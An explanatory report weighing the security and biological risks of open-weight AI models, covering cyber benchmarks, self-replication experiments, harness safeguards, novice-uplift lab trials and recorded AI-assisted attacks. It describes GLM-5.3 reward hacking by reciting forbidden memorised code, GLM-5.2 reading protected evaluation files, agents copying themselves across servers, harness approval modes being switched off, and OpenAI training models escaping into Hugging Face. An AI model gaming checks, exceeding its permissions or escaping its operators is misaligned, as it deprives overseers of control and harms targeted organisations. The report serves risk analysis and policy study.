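Irregular's *CyScenarioBench* tests whether a model can carry out an attack with many interdependent steps. Irregular takes the decisions and constraints from real incidents and builds new simulated organisations around them, with working websites, simulated employees and monitoring tools that react to the attacker. It keeps the scenarios private so that developers can't train on them. The monitoring tools make this a harder test than the British institute's network simulation, which had no defences that reacted, although Irregular admits that no simulation captures the full complexity of a real company.

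Irregular's *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* found that GLM-5.2 completed none of the scenarios. The model often got through the early stages but then failed to build on that progress. Its technical skill on short tasks was comparable to Claude Opus 4.6's, so its main weakness was in sustaining a long attack.

Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* that GLM-5.3 completed three of 13 scenarios at least once and refused none. In those three, it used one compromised application to reach internal services, opened other routes through the network, coordinated work on several machines, and repaired its own scripts. This was the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten scenarios in a similar but not identical test, according to AsiaOne. GLM-5.3's result is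 weak evidence of reliability because a single success was enough for a scenario to count as completed, however many other attempts failed.

Irregular also planted flaws in open-source programs and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. The model had learned some of the original code in training and could use it to see what had changed. Remembered code contributed to about 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined. Those tests did not forbid this, and Irregular has seen closed models do the same. In separate tests, Irregular explicitly told GLM-5.3 not to output code from memory, but the model repeatedly did so word for word and used the code to reach the right answers. Irregular classes this as reward hacking, in which a model gets a high-scoring result while ignoring the restrictions on how to get it.

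These violations can cause accidents even when no user is malicious. Suppose a company tells an agent to repair a server without touching the customer database. If the quickest repair involves touching the database, a model that prioritizes finishing the task over following the restriction may do it anyway. The mistake is more dangerous if the model is skilled at finding ways through a network.

The evidence for such an accident is indirect. Reciting code is a mild violation, and a model may not always be able to tell memory from reasoning. Z.ai disclosed behavior by GLM-5.2 that is closer to the database example. According to Semgrep, the model read protected evaluation files and downloaded reference solutions during training to raise its score, and Z.ai built a guard to stop it. AsiaOne reports that Reuters found at least 20 studies of deception, concealed failures or attempts to get around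 restrictions by agents built on Chinese models. Reuters found no evidence that any of these agents had escaped their operators' control, though some agents at American companies had.

### Can agents copy themselves?

An agent that could obtain computing power, copy itself onto it and keep running would be much harder to stop than one on a single machine. The British institute's RepliBench split this ability into tasks in 2025: obtaining resources, getting weights out of a protected system, installing them elsewhere and persisting. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a better than even chance of succeeding within ten attempts on 15 of 20 groups of tasks. The institute later reported that success rates on its replication tests rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025. But passing the tasks separately doesn't prove that a model can do them all in sequence.

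In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) tested the sequence in May by telling agents to break into a prepared server, copy a model and its harness onto it, and get the copy running. The open Qwen models copied themselves. The Claude models had no access to their own weights, so they copied Qwen's. The table gives the share of runs that reached each stage, excluding runs in which the model refused.

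| Model | Gained control of the server | Copied the weights | Got the copy working |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | 64% | 19% | 19% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 58% | 56% | 33% |
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | 100% | 22% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 100% | 86% | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 97% | 97% | 81% |

All three Claude models used the same harness, so the rise from 6% to 81% in nine months came from the models. Qwen3.5-122B refused in 62% of its runs, and would score 7% if refusals counted as failures. An attacker could remove the refusals by fine-tuning, though Air and colleagues did not try this. Qwen3.6-27B is more worrying in practice, because it outperformed the larger model while running on a single data-centre chip that costs $1 to $2 an hour to rent.

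Copies could also make further copies. In one run, Qwen3.6-27B spread from one machine to three more, on three continents, in 2 hours 41 minutes without human help after the first prompt. In repeated tests of Qwen3.5-122B, the success rate fell to 9% on the second server and 6% on the third, each with a different kind of flaw.

Whether such agents would spread widely depends on more than the success rate. If each copy attacks n suitable servers before someone stops it, and each attack succeeds with probability p, the average number of new copies it makes is

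R = n × p

The population grows if R is greater than 1. For that, each copy would need to reach just over three suitable servers at Qwen3.6-27B's 33% success rate, about 17 at 6%, and more than a thousand if real defences cut the rate to 0.1%.

Real servers would be much harder to break into than the ones in this experiment. Air and colleagues planted one easy flaw in each server, left out defensive software and told the agent where to find the target. A suitable server also needs an expensive chip with enough memory, and few machines on the internet have one. Air and colleagues think finding such machines would probably be the main obstacle, but they did not test that step.

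There is less evidence about whether copies can keep running. *SOCK* (Raizada, Chavarria and colleagues, 2025) required copies to persist and to work in different computing environments, and found that 2025 models had trouble retaining context and coordinating several agents. The last copy in Air and colleagues' chain was still working when they ended the experiment, but no defender had tried to remove it.

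A closed model that tried to spread would first have to steal its own weights from its developer, whereas an open model can get its weights from public websites. In some runs, the agents did this on their own initiative, downloading the weights from Hugging Face instead of copying them from the first machine. No model attempted to replicate spontaneously in the British institute's tests, however, so the more immediate concern is someone deliberately setting an agent to spread.

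### Should harnesses be controlled like weights?

The strongest case for control concerns specialised harnesses. Semgrep's results suggest that such a harness can turn an expert's knowledge of where to look into a large gain for any model. A public harness for breaking into systems could pass that knowledge to people who lack it. But the expertise may fit in very little text. Cloudflare, which protects websites from attack, built its flaw-finding system from about 450 lines of instructions. It says the real value is in the prompts, and recommends designing such systems to work with any model. Text that short is easy to copy or rewrite, and defenders need the same instructions.

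Controlling general harnesses makes much less sense. Training a model's weights takes thousands of chips, while a working harness can be a hundred lines of ordinary code. In Liu and Han's test, GLM-5.3 Flash fixed about 20 of the 45 hardest bugs, each of which annotators had rated as more than an hour's work. Writing a simple harness is easier than fixing those bugs, so anyone who has the weights can ask the model for the code in a chat window and save it to a file. A ban on publishing harnesses would therefore inconvenience their many lawful users without stopping a competent attacker, and it would leave existing copies in circulation.

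A harness can still make an agent safer by asking permission before risky commands, recording what the agent does and stopping it when it has spent too much. The security company NSFOCUS has a harness that logs every tool call and its cost, and limits each task to four and a half hours. Spending limits mostly affect runs that are going badly. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, the typical failed run produced 1.6 to 2 times as much text as the typical successful one. Logs also make it possible to follow Irregular's advice to monitor an agent's reasoning and actions as well as its final answer.

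Removing these protections from public code takes little effort. The two open harnesses in Air and colleagues' experiment, Codex CLI and Qwen Code CLI, normally ask before running commands, but both have a mode that turns this off. The step limit is a setting in all three harnesses that Liu and Han compared. Users can delete the logs on their own machines or the code that writes them. If a protection has no setting, a programmer or a coding model has to find the relevant lines, remove them and check that the program still runs. One person can then publish the altered version for everyone else to use.

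Cautious default settings can prevent accidents among users who leave them on, which is a reason to ask developers of popular harnesses to include them, but an attacker will turn them off.

Even honest users shouldn't rely on the harness alone, because an agent that can run any command may be able to change the harness's settings. A limit the agent can't change is safer, such as a separate account without access to sensitive files or a spending cap set by the model's provider. In 71% of Liu and Han's early trials of DeepSeek and Qwen models with web access, the agent downloaded the published repair for the bug it was supposed to fix. They discarded those runs and blocked the agents' internet access at the network level, where no setting in the harness could restore it.

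## Trials of whether AI helps novices with biology

The comparison between open-weight models and nuclear weapons depends heavily on biology. Hackers can do great damage, but they need a way into each system. A contagious virus spreads by itself, so one attacker could in principle kill on a scale otherwise possible only for states. The influenza pandemic of 1918 killed 50 to 100 million people. COVID-19 spread around the world in weeks, while vaccines took over a year to develop and distribute. Amodei worries about this kind of delay.

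An attacker would need a pathogen capable of starting a new pandemic. Gopal, Helm-Burger and colleagues (2023), in *Will releasing the weights of future large language models grant widespread access*, found no credible example in the published literature except smallpox, which they considered largely out of reach for anyone but a state. They also cited an estimate that as many as 30,000 researchers have the skills to assemble an influenza virus. The fear is that open-weight AI could give such skills to many more people, including some who want to kill.

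### What an uplift trial measures

Uplift is the improvement in what people can do when they have AI. In an uplift trial, researchers randomly assign people to use either the internet alone or the internet and AI, give everyone the same tasks, and compare the success rates. Random assignment makes it unlikely that the more talented people all end up in one group. Researchers usually report the result as a ratio, the success rate with AI divided by the rate without it.

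Suppose 10 of 50 people complete a task with the help of a new model. What this proves depends on the control group, the people who don't have the model:

| What the control group used | Successes | Ratio | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 9 of 50 | 1.1 | The model added little |
| Internet only | 2 of 50 | 5 | The model added a great deal |
| Internet and another AI model | 10 of 50 | 1 | The new model added nothing to the other one, though both may add a great deal to the internet |

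A trial with an internet-only control group measures what AI adds in total. A trial of what releasing a model's weights adds should give the control group what an attacker would otherwise use, including closed models with their safeguards on.

### The 2023 study of Llama 2

Gopal and colleagues gave 17 people, from complete beginners to graduate students in synthetic biology, one to three hours to find out how to obtain the 1918 influenza virus. The researchers chose this virus because most people now have some immunity to related strains. Each participant used both Meta's original Llama-2-70B and a version fine-tuned for about $200 to remove its refusals. The participants openly posed as bioterrorists. The original model almost always refused to help them, while the altered one almost always tried to. Nobody gathered all the necessary information, though one person came very close, and the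 models' invented references wasted a lot of time.

Gopal and colleagues concluded that releasing the weights of more capable models would spread the ability to acquire pandemic agents, however good the original safeguards were. Their experiment supports the point about safeguards, but it had no internet-only group, so it couldn't show that even the altered model helped people more than a search engine would have. They acknowledged that public sources already contained enough information to map out several routes to the virus. The experiment also tested only planning, so it didn't show whether participants could carry out their plans.

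Later trials added the missing comparison group. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) reports that OpenAI tested GPT-4 with 100 participants and found at most a mild improvement over using the internet alone, too small to rule out chance, and that RAND found no significant difference in the quality of attack plans. Trials of newer models found larger effects. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists an uplift of 2.53 times for Claude Opus 4 and 1.70 times for the smaller Claude Sonnet 4, both from 2025.

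### Tests on paper and on computers

The largest effect is on tasks that people can do at a desk. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices problems from eight sets of biology tasks, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). The novices with AI also beat experts on three of the four tests that had an expert score.

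The blog post *Novice Uplift?* reports that accuracy rose from about 5% to 17%, so even with AI the novices got most answers wrong. The design was weaker than a fully randomised trial because ten of the participants alternated between working with and without AI. The models working alone often outscored the novices who were using them, so the novices were not getting all the help the models could give. This suggests that the effect could grow.

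Nearly 90% of participants reported little difficulty in getting sensitive information from the models despite safeguards. If sensitive information was that easy to get from closed models in 2025, an open model without refusals would have added little. It would add more now if closed models' safeguards have since improved.

Open-weight models now do very well on written tests. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares the company's first open model, Beam, with 12 others on questions about laboratory work with dangerous human pathogens. A model gets credit only if it selects every correct statement and no incorrect one. All 13 models, including the oldest, gpt-oss-120b, scored between 48% and 61%, while 31% is enough to beat the median expert. The experts in such tests typically have 15 to 30 minutes per question and can't consult colleagues, so their scores understate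 what they can do at work.

Beam came first with 61%, just ahead of GLM-5.2 with 60.7%. Reflection AI nevertheless rates Beam's biological risk as "Limited", because its safety framework rates a model by whether it materially adds to the danger from comparable open models. Critics of marginal-risk assessments object to this moving baseline. The company also ran a planning trial in which 20 people used either Beam or Kimi K3. The median score was zero in both groups, so the task was probably too hard to separate the models. Comparing two open models also can't show how much more either one helps than the internet alone.

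### The laboratory trial of 2025

The best evidence on practical work comes from a trial by the non-profit Active Site. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial, which involved 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They could attend 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. Seventy-seven of them, chosen at random, could use the leading models from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic as well as the internet, while the other 76 could use only the internet. The developers' filters for dangerous requests were off, so the trial came fairly close to testing models without safeguards.

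The participants attempted five tasks that resemble the steps of making a virus from its genetic sequence, using a relatively safe virus that can't replicate by itself. They had a fully equipped laboratory but no instructions, and had to choose their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The staff who judged the results didn't know who had used AI. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* gives the success rates:

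| Task | AI and internet | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring tiny volumes of liquid | 82% | 78% |
| Growing human cells (core task) | 69% | 55% |
| Assembling DNA (core task) | 16% | 18% |
| Producing the virus (core task) | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring RNA | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5% | 7% |

Hong and colleagues decided in advance that the main result would be the share of people who completed all three core tasks. Four people did so with AI and five without it, a ratio of 0.79. The 95% confidence interval is 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with AI cutting the success rate by three quarters or multiplying it by more than two and a half. If two more people in the AI group had succeeded, that group would have had the higher success rate.

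So few participants succeeded that the trial was too small to reliably detect an effect of AI. Its designers had expected success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they observed, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

The other results mostly favour AI, though only slightly. People with AI had a higher success rate on 21 of the 22 smaller steps that Hong and colleagues tracked. They grew cells successfully about six days sooner and in fewer attempts. Among people who attended nearly all the sessions, 80% of the AI group and 63% of the other group succeeded at that task. That difference is statistically significant, but it is one of many comparisons, some of which could be significant by chance.

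After the trial, Hong and colleagues combined all five tasks in one statistical model and estimated that AI makes a novice 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical task (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62). This is fairly good evidence against a large effect, such as a fivefold improvement, but it can't rule out a modest one, which could still matter in a long project. If AI made each of three independent steps 1.42 times as likely to succeed, the whole project would be about 2.9 times as likely to succeed (1.42³). But in the same statistical model, the estimated improvement for the three core tasks together was only 1.32 times, so the trial gives no sign of such compounding.

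### Unskilled hands or bad advice

Tacit knowledge is know-how that is hard to put into words and is learned mainly by practice, such as judging by eye whether cells are healthy. Some biologists think it explains why AI does well on written tests but helps little in the laboratory. If they are right, a model that gave better answers would still not make a novice much more dangerous. Both groups in the trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because a video can show a technique that text can only describe.

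The DNA task at first seemed to support this explanation. Of the 60 people in the AI group who requested materials for it, 56 appeared to have chosen correctly, but only 12 finished. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, rechecked the participants' notebooks and conversations with the models. They found that many people had requested several pieces of DNA and then used the wrong ones. In their last attempts, 27 people used the wrong pieces and four more used the wrong method. That leaves 29 who could have succeeded. The 12 who did are 41% of that group, compared with 21% of the 56 who had appeared to choose correctly.

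The models had often given incorrect advice about this choice, which requires only a computer. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes, so a new trial could well find a larger effect. The 41% may overstate how well novices handle the practical work, because those who chose correctly may also have been more careful in the laboratory. But the recount does show that many of the failures had little to do with manual skill.

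Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, object to treating all laboratory skill as one obstacle. They estimate that a novice can learn basic handling in days with supervision or weeks without it, and how to follow a long procedure in weeks to months, but that diagnosing an unfamiliar failure takes years of experience. They argue that the simplest route to misuse requires only the basic skills.

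The trial supports part of this argument. Although growing cells was expected to be difficult without a mentor, more than half of the internet-only group managed it. But 93% of that group failed to complete the three core tasks, even with free materials and a laboratory already set up for them. A real attacker would have to obtain the materials and laboratory and then combine the tasks into one project, but could take much longer than eight weeks.

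Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, also think that safety assessments rely too much on tacit knowledge as a barrier. They point to a Norwegian ultranationalist who taught himself the chemistry needed to build a bomb. His case shows that a determined amateur can learn difficult practical work, but it is weak evidence of how often amateurs succeed, since those who fail rarely become known. Skill in making explosives may also be a poor predictor of skill in growing viruses.

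Automation could reduce the need for hands-on laboratory skill. *ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) found that AI agents beat the median expert at three computer-based biology tasks. One of these was programming a laboratory robot, and in follow-up experiments a robot running a model's scripts assembled DNA. Researchers in Shanghai have since built AutoDNA, a laboratory in which agents plan experiments and operate the instruments. *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents* (Turner, 2026) notes that people still built the laboratory, prepared its chemicals and dealt with some equipment failures, and that it did not work with living cells.

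### What a trial of an open agent would add

The 2025 trial is relevant to open models because OpenAI's o3 was among the models that participants used, and a fine-tuned gpt-oss roughly matched o3 on biology tests that August. Today's open models are more capable, and an agent could make better use of a model than the participants did. It could read the list of materials, check DNA sequences with ordinary software and keep a record of every attempt. It could also ask for photographs of the cells at set times, whereas 40% of the trial's AI group never uploaded an image.

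A new trial should have three groups: one with only the internet, one that also has a closed model with its safeguards on, and one that has the internet and an open model with its refusals removed, running in a public harness. The difference between the last two groups would measure what open release adds. The trial would probably underestimate it, because the tasks have to be harmless, and a closed model may help with harmless work but refuse the dangerous version. Separate tests of refusals could partly correct for this.

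Such a trial would have to be large. Let p₁ be the success rate in one group and p₂ the rate in another. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual level of significance, each group needs about

n ≈ 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

Detecting a rise from 6.6% to 13.2% would take about 320 people in each of three groups, or 960 in all. The first trial cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year, according to METR (2026), a research organisation that helped run it. At the same cost per person, a trial of 960 people would cost about $12 million. Researchers could save money by measuring success at smaller steps, where it is more common, but the results would be weaker evidence of whether anyone could complete the whole task.

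Active Site intends to repeat its trial, and Reflection AI had begun its own laboratory trials by November 2026. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters predicted that the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak would be twice as high if a repeat of Active Site's trial found a fivefold uplift.

A repeat trial with novices would still leave out people with some training, who can recognise bad advice and already have much of the practical skill. They may be the most likely to fail without a model but succeed with one, and none of the laboratory trials described here tested them.

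## Recorded attacks and accidents

Real attacks can show things that a simulation cannot, such as whether an agent can get past defences that nobody has weakened for a test. But no one keeps a complete record of them, and investigators often have much better evidence about who was behind an attack than about which model and harness they used, or vice versa.

The table sorts the main public cases by model and harness. A proprietary harness, such as Anthropic's Claude Code, is one that a company controls, and a custom harness is one that an organisation builds for its own use.

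| Case | Model | Harness | Reported effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Espionage against about 30 organisations, September 2025 | Closed (Claude) | Proprietary (Claude Code) | A few successful break-ins |
| OpenAI's models enter Hugging Face, summer 2026 | Closed, still in development | Custom (OpenAI's training system) | Access to some datasets and credentials |
| Attack started from Telegram, reported July 2026 | Open (DeepSeek) | Open (Hermes Agent) | Three confirmed breaches, over 460 targets |
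| Attack on Taiwan's government, reported August 2026 | Unclear | Open | Unclear |
| Campaign in Thailand, Taiwan and Afghanistan, 2026 | Open (DeepSeek V4-Pro) | Proprietary (Claude Code) | Attacks on government and financial systems |
| South Korean banks, September to October 2026 | Apparently several, open and closed | Open (ARTEX) and proprietary (Claude Code) | Stolen data |
| ConnectWise and other organisations, September to October 2026 | Unclear | Open (ARTEX) | Privileged access at many organisations |
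| Foreign ministries and others, October 2026 | Open (DeepSeek) and another commercial model | Open (ARTEX) | Extensive intrusions at two ministries |

The rows may overlap. Two involve Taiwan, and each security company invents its own names for hacking groups, so two reports can describe the same people under different names.

### The campaign run through Claude Code

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic detected hackers using Claude Code to spy on government agencies, banks, technology firms and chemical manufacturers. The hackers chose the targets and manipulated Claude into attacking them. Anthropic said Claude then did 80 to 90% of the tactical work without human help, including searching for weaknesses and extracting and analysing data (Kozlowskyj, 2025, *Anthropic AI cyberattacks*). Only a few of the attacks succeeded.

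That percentage probably overstates the model's independence, because choosing a target can matter more than hundreds of routine commands. Anthropic attributed the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group it calls GTG-1002. Its logs are strong evidence of what the hackers did with Claude but weaker evidence of who employed them.

Keeping Claude's weights private did not prevent the campaign. It did allow Anthropic to notice it, suspend the accounts and warn the victims.

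### OpenAI's models inside Hugging Face

On the podcast ChinaTalk, Joshua Saxe, who started the team at Meta that tested models' hacking ability and later co-founded a security company, described how OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face without anyone intending it. OpenAI was using reinforcement learning to train a model on tasks that take many hours, with thousands of copies working in parallel. Twice early on, models broke out of their training environment but stayed within OpenAI's own systems. OpenAI detected this and thought it had fixed the problem, but models broke out a third time and got into Hugging Face. The episode lasted many weeks.

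Saxe does not know first-hand what happened inside OpenAI, but he believes basic precautions would have stopped it. The models could download software packages from the internet, which helped them escape, and apparently nobody was monitoring them. He said Anthropic, Meta, Irregular and the British institute had all had similar incidents in the past year or so. He blames the pressure to release new models quickly, which he thinks has left the laboratories with the security habits of a graduate-student computer lab.

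In *When Guardrails Go Wrong*, written that week, the computer scientist Andrew Ng concluded instead that open models make defence easier and increase safety. He pointed out that a closed model had carried out the attack, through tens of thousands of automated actions, while the open model GLM-5.2 had helped the investigators after a closed model refused. Hugging Face could also run GLM-5.2 on its own servers, so it did not have to send the logs, including credentials, to another company.

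His argument about the logs is strong, because using even a closed model that never refused would normally have meant sending them to its provider. His argument about the refusal is weaker, because a closed developer could make exceptions for verified defenders. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to understand and respond to a break-in that had already happened, so the case is not evidence that open models prevent attacks.

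The accident also does not show that closed models are more dangerous than open ones. It required a capable model, a route to the internet and a lack of monitoring, and a careless user of an open model could create the same conditions. OpenAI could at least shut down its own training run.

### Open models in the field

Unit 42, the research arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks, reported the clearest example of an attack using an open model in an open harness. A Chinese-speaking attacker gave Hermes Agent, running DeepSeek, a single instruction over Telegram. Without further human input, the agent found systems exposed to the internet and chose published exploits to use on them. According to Aviatrix, a network security company that summarised the case, the campaign targeted more than 460 systems, but many attempts failed because the exploit did not suit the system's setup. Unit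 42 confirmed three breaches.

The success rate was under 1%, or slightly higher if some breaches went unnoticed. That would be a poor result for a spy who needs to get into one particular ministry, but three break-ins from one message may be well worth having for a criminal who will take any victim. The agent used flaws that were already public, and a system with the available patches installed would have been much harder to enter.

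Much less is public about the attack on Taiwan's government. Axios reported in mid-August that researchers at the security firm Dream had found open-source AI agents behind the automated attack. "Open-source" could describe the harness, the model or both, so the case alone adds little to the argument about open weights.

In another campaign, hackers used an open model, DeepSeek V4-Pro, for reasoning and a proprietary harness, Claude Code, to carry out commands, according to the security company Deepwatch. They attacked government systems, supply chains and financial infrastructure in Thailand, Taiwan and Afghanistan, and prepared phishing messages for American government bodies. Analysts attributed the campaign with high confidence to suspected Chinese state-sponsored hackers. Because Claude Code can be run with another company's model, finding it on an attacker's machine does not prove that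 the attacker used a Claude model.

### ARTEX

In autumn 2026, an open harness called ARTEX appeared in many cases. ARTEX is a tool for penetration testing, in which a company has its own systems attacked to find their weaknesses. It coordinates agents that can go from scouting a target to copying out its data with little human help, and it works with any model. Its developer published the code on GitHub earlier that year.

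Between late September and early October, someone used ARTEX to break into several South Korean financial institutions and steal data (CrowdStrike, *Unknown Threat Actor Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Target South Korean Finance*, 2026). The suspect may be a 26-year-old in the Chinese province of Guangdong who also used Claude Code (AsiaOne, *CrowdStrike says China-based suspect used AI tools in South Korean bank hacks*, 2026), but CrowdStrike could not confirm the link (Stanciuc, *CrowdStrike links South Korean bank breaches to AI tools*, 2026). If the link is correct, one person broke into several financial institutions, which fits the proliferation argument better than another state campaign would.

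The largest operation was against ConnectWise, which sells software for managing other companies' computers. The hackers stole credentials from its backup service and used them to enter customers' Microsoft 365 accounts. Microsoft's *AI-driven, large-scale nation-state campaign using ARTEX enables supply chain compromise* (2026) attributes the attack to Storm-0940, a group aligned with the Chinese state. *Microsoft pins ConnectWise supply-chain attack to China-state aligned threat group* (Kapko, 2026) says the group reached, but did not necessarily break into, more than 2,250 tenants, the separate areas that Microsoft's cloud customers use, at 2,900 sign-in attempts per minute. Most of the group's targeting failed.

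The sign-in rate that attracted attention is weak evidence of what AI added, because simple password-guessing programs made thousands of attempts per minute long before language models existed. Microsoft counted about 111,000 failed sign-ins on 11 October. At 2,900 a minute, that many would take only 38 minutes, so the hackers probably worked in bursts. Account lockouts, an old and simple defence, made up nearly 98% of the responses.

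*Microsoft blames ConnectWise attacks on Chinese state hacker using ARTEX AI agents* (Greig, 2026) reports that in several cases the group went from choosing a target to having privileged access in under three hours. This figure is more informative, but Microsoft gives no comparable time for the group's earlier attacks. Microsoft linked the ConnectWise attack to Storm-0940 through matching internet addresses, which are useful evidence but not proof, because hackers can share or rent the machines behind an address.

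The best evidence that an open model did serious damage comes from a third ARTEX campaign. CrowdStrike's *VAPOR PANDA Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Grow Global Espionage Campaign* (2026) describes how a group linked to China ran the harness with DeepSeek and another commercial model. The machine coordinating the attacks was at times open to outsiders, so CrowdStrike could recover the agents' transcripts. Bot Mutiny's summary of the findings, *CrowdStrike Says China-Linked Group Used ARTEX AI Agents and DeepSeek* (2026), reports that the group targeted more than 200 organisations, extensively compromised the foreign ministries of two Latin American countries, probably compromised a third, and broke into an interior ministry in the Middle East. The transcripts are good evidence that agents took part, but CrowdStrike alone attributed the campaign to China, and no government or victim had confirmed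 the attribution.

ARTEX's developer had announced on 8 October that he would stop updating the tool and close its source code because of the misuse. CrowdStrike saw this group's machine begin its attacks on 17 October. Closing the project could not remove the copies people already had, and a harness that works with any model benefits from every new model even if no one updates it.

By late November, Microsoft had identified six groups that had abused ARTEX, which it lists in *What defenders need to know about ARTEX* (2026). Two of them, Onyx Sleet and Pearl Sleet, have the "Sleet" label that Microsoft gives to North Korean groups, so the tool had spread beyond Chinese hackers. Microsoft says the groups used ARTEX to speed up work they already did, such as scouting networks and attacking passwords.

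These campaigns are stronger evidence about open harnesses than about open weights. The ConnectWise reports do not identify the model. DeepSeek publishes its weights but also sells access to its models online, so hackers who used DeepSeek may have been customers of that service. In that case DeepSeek would have logs of the attacks, though as a Chinese company it might not share them with American investigators.

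### Did logging keep attackers away?

About a week after GLM-5.2 came out in June 2026, Saxe argued in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* that the danger from agents had just changed. Until then, an attacker who wanted a good agent had to keep fake accounts open with a closed developer and trick the model into helping. Even if that worked, the developer logged everything, so anyone who discovered the attack later could learn the attacker's methods, goals and targets.

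Saxe thought this risk had helped limit attackers' use of agents. GLM-5.2 removed the risk, because an attacker could run the model privately "in a warehouse somewhere". He expected a black market in access to such models, and thought attackers would probably adopt agents on a large scale before the end of the year. He proposed getting the best models to defenders sooner.

The timing of the cases fits his argument, since the attacks that investigators tied to an open model by a known date all became public in July or later. But hackers' tools were improving for other reasons too, and more investigators were looking for AI. DeepSeek is the open model that keeps appearing in these cases, and DeepSeek V4-Pro came out about two months before GLM-5.2. The spies of 2025 used Claude despite the logs, and the suspect in the Korean case apparently still used Claude Code a year later, so logging deters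 some attackers at most. The hackers who paired DeepSeek with Claude Code may have been among those deterred, because they got a polished harness without showing Anthropic their reasoning.

On ChinaTalk, some time after the Hugging Face incident, Saxe described a calmer situation than his essay had predicted. He said attackers still relied mostly on deceiving people and exploiting known flaws, while defenders had used AI to fix tens of thousands of flaws. He thought models could now carry out every stage of an attack, but not stealthily. He also suggested that weaker state hacking programmes might gain more from AI than the best ones, which already have skilled staff.

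Lambert said that GLM-5.3 had done little visible harm on 6 October, when its weights had been public for more than a month. He was responding to statements like that of the podcast host Rob Wiblin, who said in April that if Mythos Preview reached criminals or hostile states, "it would be an actual disaster." According to *GLM-5.3* (Blanco, 2026), a Spanish-language account of Lambert's post, he also pointed out that most documented attacks used closed models rather than open ones. He acknowledged that he had a lot to learn about cybersecurity and that the real answer would take years.

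CrowdStrike published its findings on the Korean banks the next day. *Chinese-speaking hacker possibly linked to AI-driven attacks on S. Korean banks* (The Korea Times, 2026) lists "GLM-5.3 and Grok 4.6 hacking tools" among its keywords, along with DeepSeek V4.1-Flash and Claude Code. This connects GLM-5.3 to a serious attack but does not show what the model did or whether the attacker needed it. By the end of October, CrowdStrike had also linked DeepSeek to the break-ins at foreign ministries. Lambert's observation is therefore doubtful for GLM-5.3 and no longer holds for open-weight models as a group.

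His prediction that harm would accelerate rather than jump suddenly has held up better. Foreign ministries have long been targets of computer espionage, and none of the cases above crippled a country's infrastructure. During the October surge of flaw disclosures, which people began calling "Black October", attackers used one of the flaws, PHP2Shell, against targets in four countries. *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network* (Corvin, 2026) reports that they compromised 24 firewalls and got into a network linked to the US government. The attacks did real damage, but they aren't evidence for or against open weights without evidence of which model, if any, the attackers used.

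### What a month without reports is worth

Suppose that attackers used a model in N serious attacks during some period, and that each attack had a probability q of being publicly tied to the model by the end of it. The chance that the public hears of none is

P(no reports) = (1 − q)^N

If there were ten attacks and investigators had a 50% chance of identifying the model used in each, the chance of the public hearing nothing would be about 0.1%, so a lack of reports would be strong evidence that the attacks had not happened. If investigators had only a 5% chance of identifying the model in each attack, the chance of the public hearing nothing would be about 60%.

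For an open model, q is probably low. When someone misuses a closed model, its developer can search the logs and match them to a victim's report. Someone running downloaded weights on a private machine leaves the developer no such record, and the victim sees only commands arriving over the network, which may look the same whichever model wrote them. CrowdStrike learned so much about the attacks on the ministries because the attackers left a machine exposed, and more careful attackers would not appear in the table.

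The same problem affects the comparison between open and closed models. If investigators identify the model in half of attacks with closed models but in only one in twenty with open models, equal numbers of attacks will produce ten times as many reports about closed models as about open ones.

Attribution also takes time. Anthropic had complete logs of the Claude Code campaign but didn't tell the public until November 2025, at least six weeks after detecting it. When Lambert wrote, GLM-5.3's weights had been available for less than six weeks, and attackers would have needed part of that time to build the model into their tools. Some cases become public quickly. CrowdStrike published its findings on the ministries 12 days after the first attacks it saw from the exposed machine. But nobody can yet measure the delay for attacks that are still secret.

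If an attack shut down hospitals or a power grid, the public would know within hours, even if nobody ever identified the model used. The lack of such an event by late 2026 is fairly good evidence against the most alarming short-term forecasts, but poor evidence on whether open models are increasing ordinary theft and espionage.

### Non-state attackers and the first major attack

Most of the attackers investigators have named in these cases are groups linked to states, which could already hack before they had agents. The proliferation argument is more about people who lacked that ability. UNIDIR, the United Nations' disarmament research institute, announced a project on such people in *Countering the proliferation of artificial intelligence* (2025). It planned to map how malicious actors could get hold of AI, then assess whether existing non-proliferation and arms control arrangements could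 help prevent it. *Open-source AI and its implications for international security* (Lopez Conte, 2026), which the institute published in November, examines the growing risk that open-source AI will spread to malicious non-state actors and why policy has not kept up.

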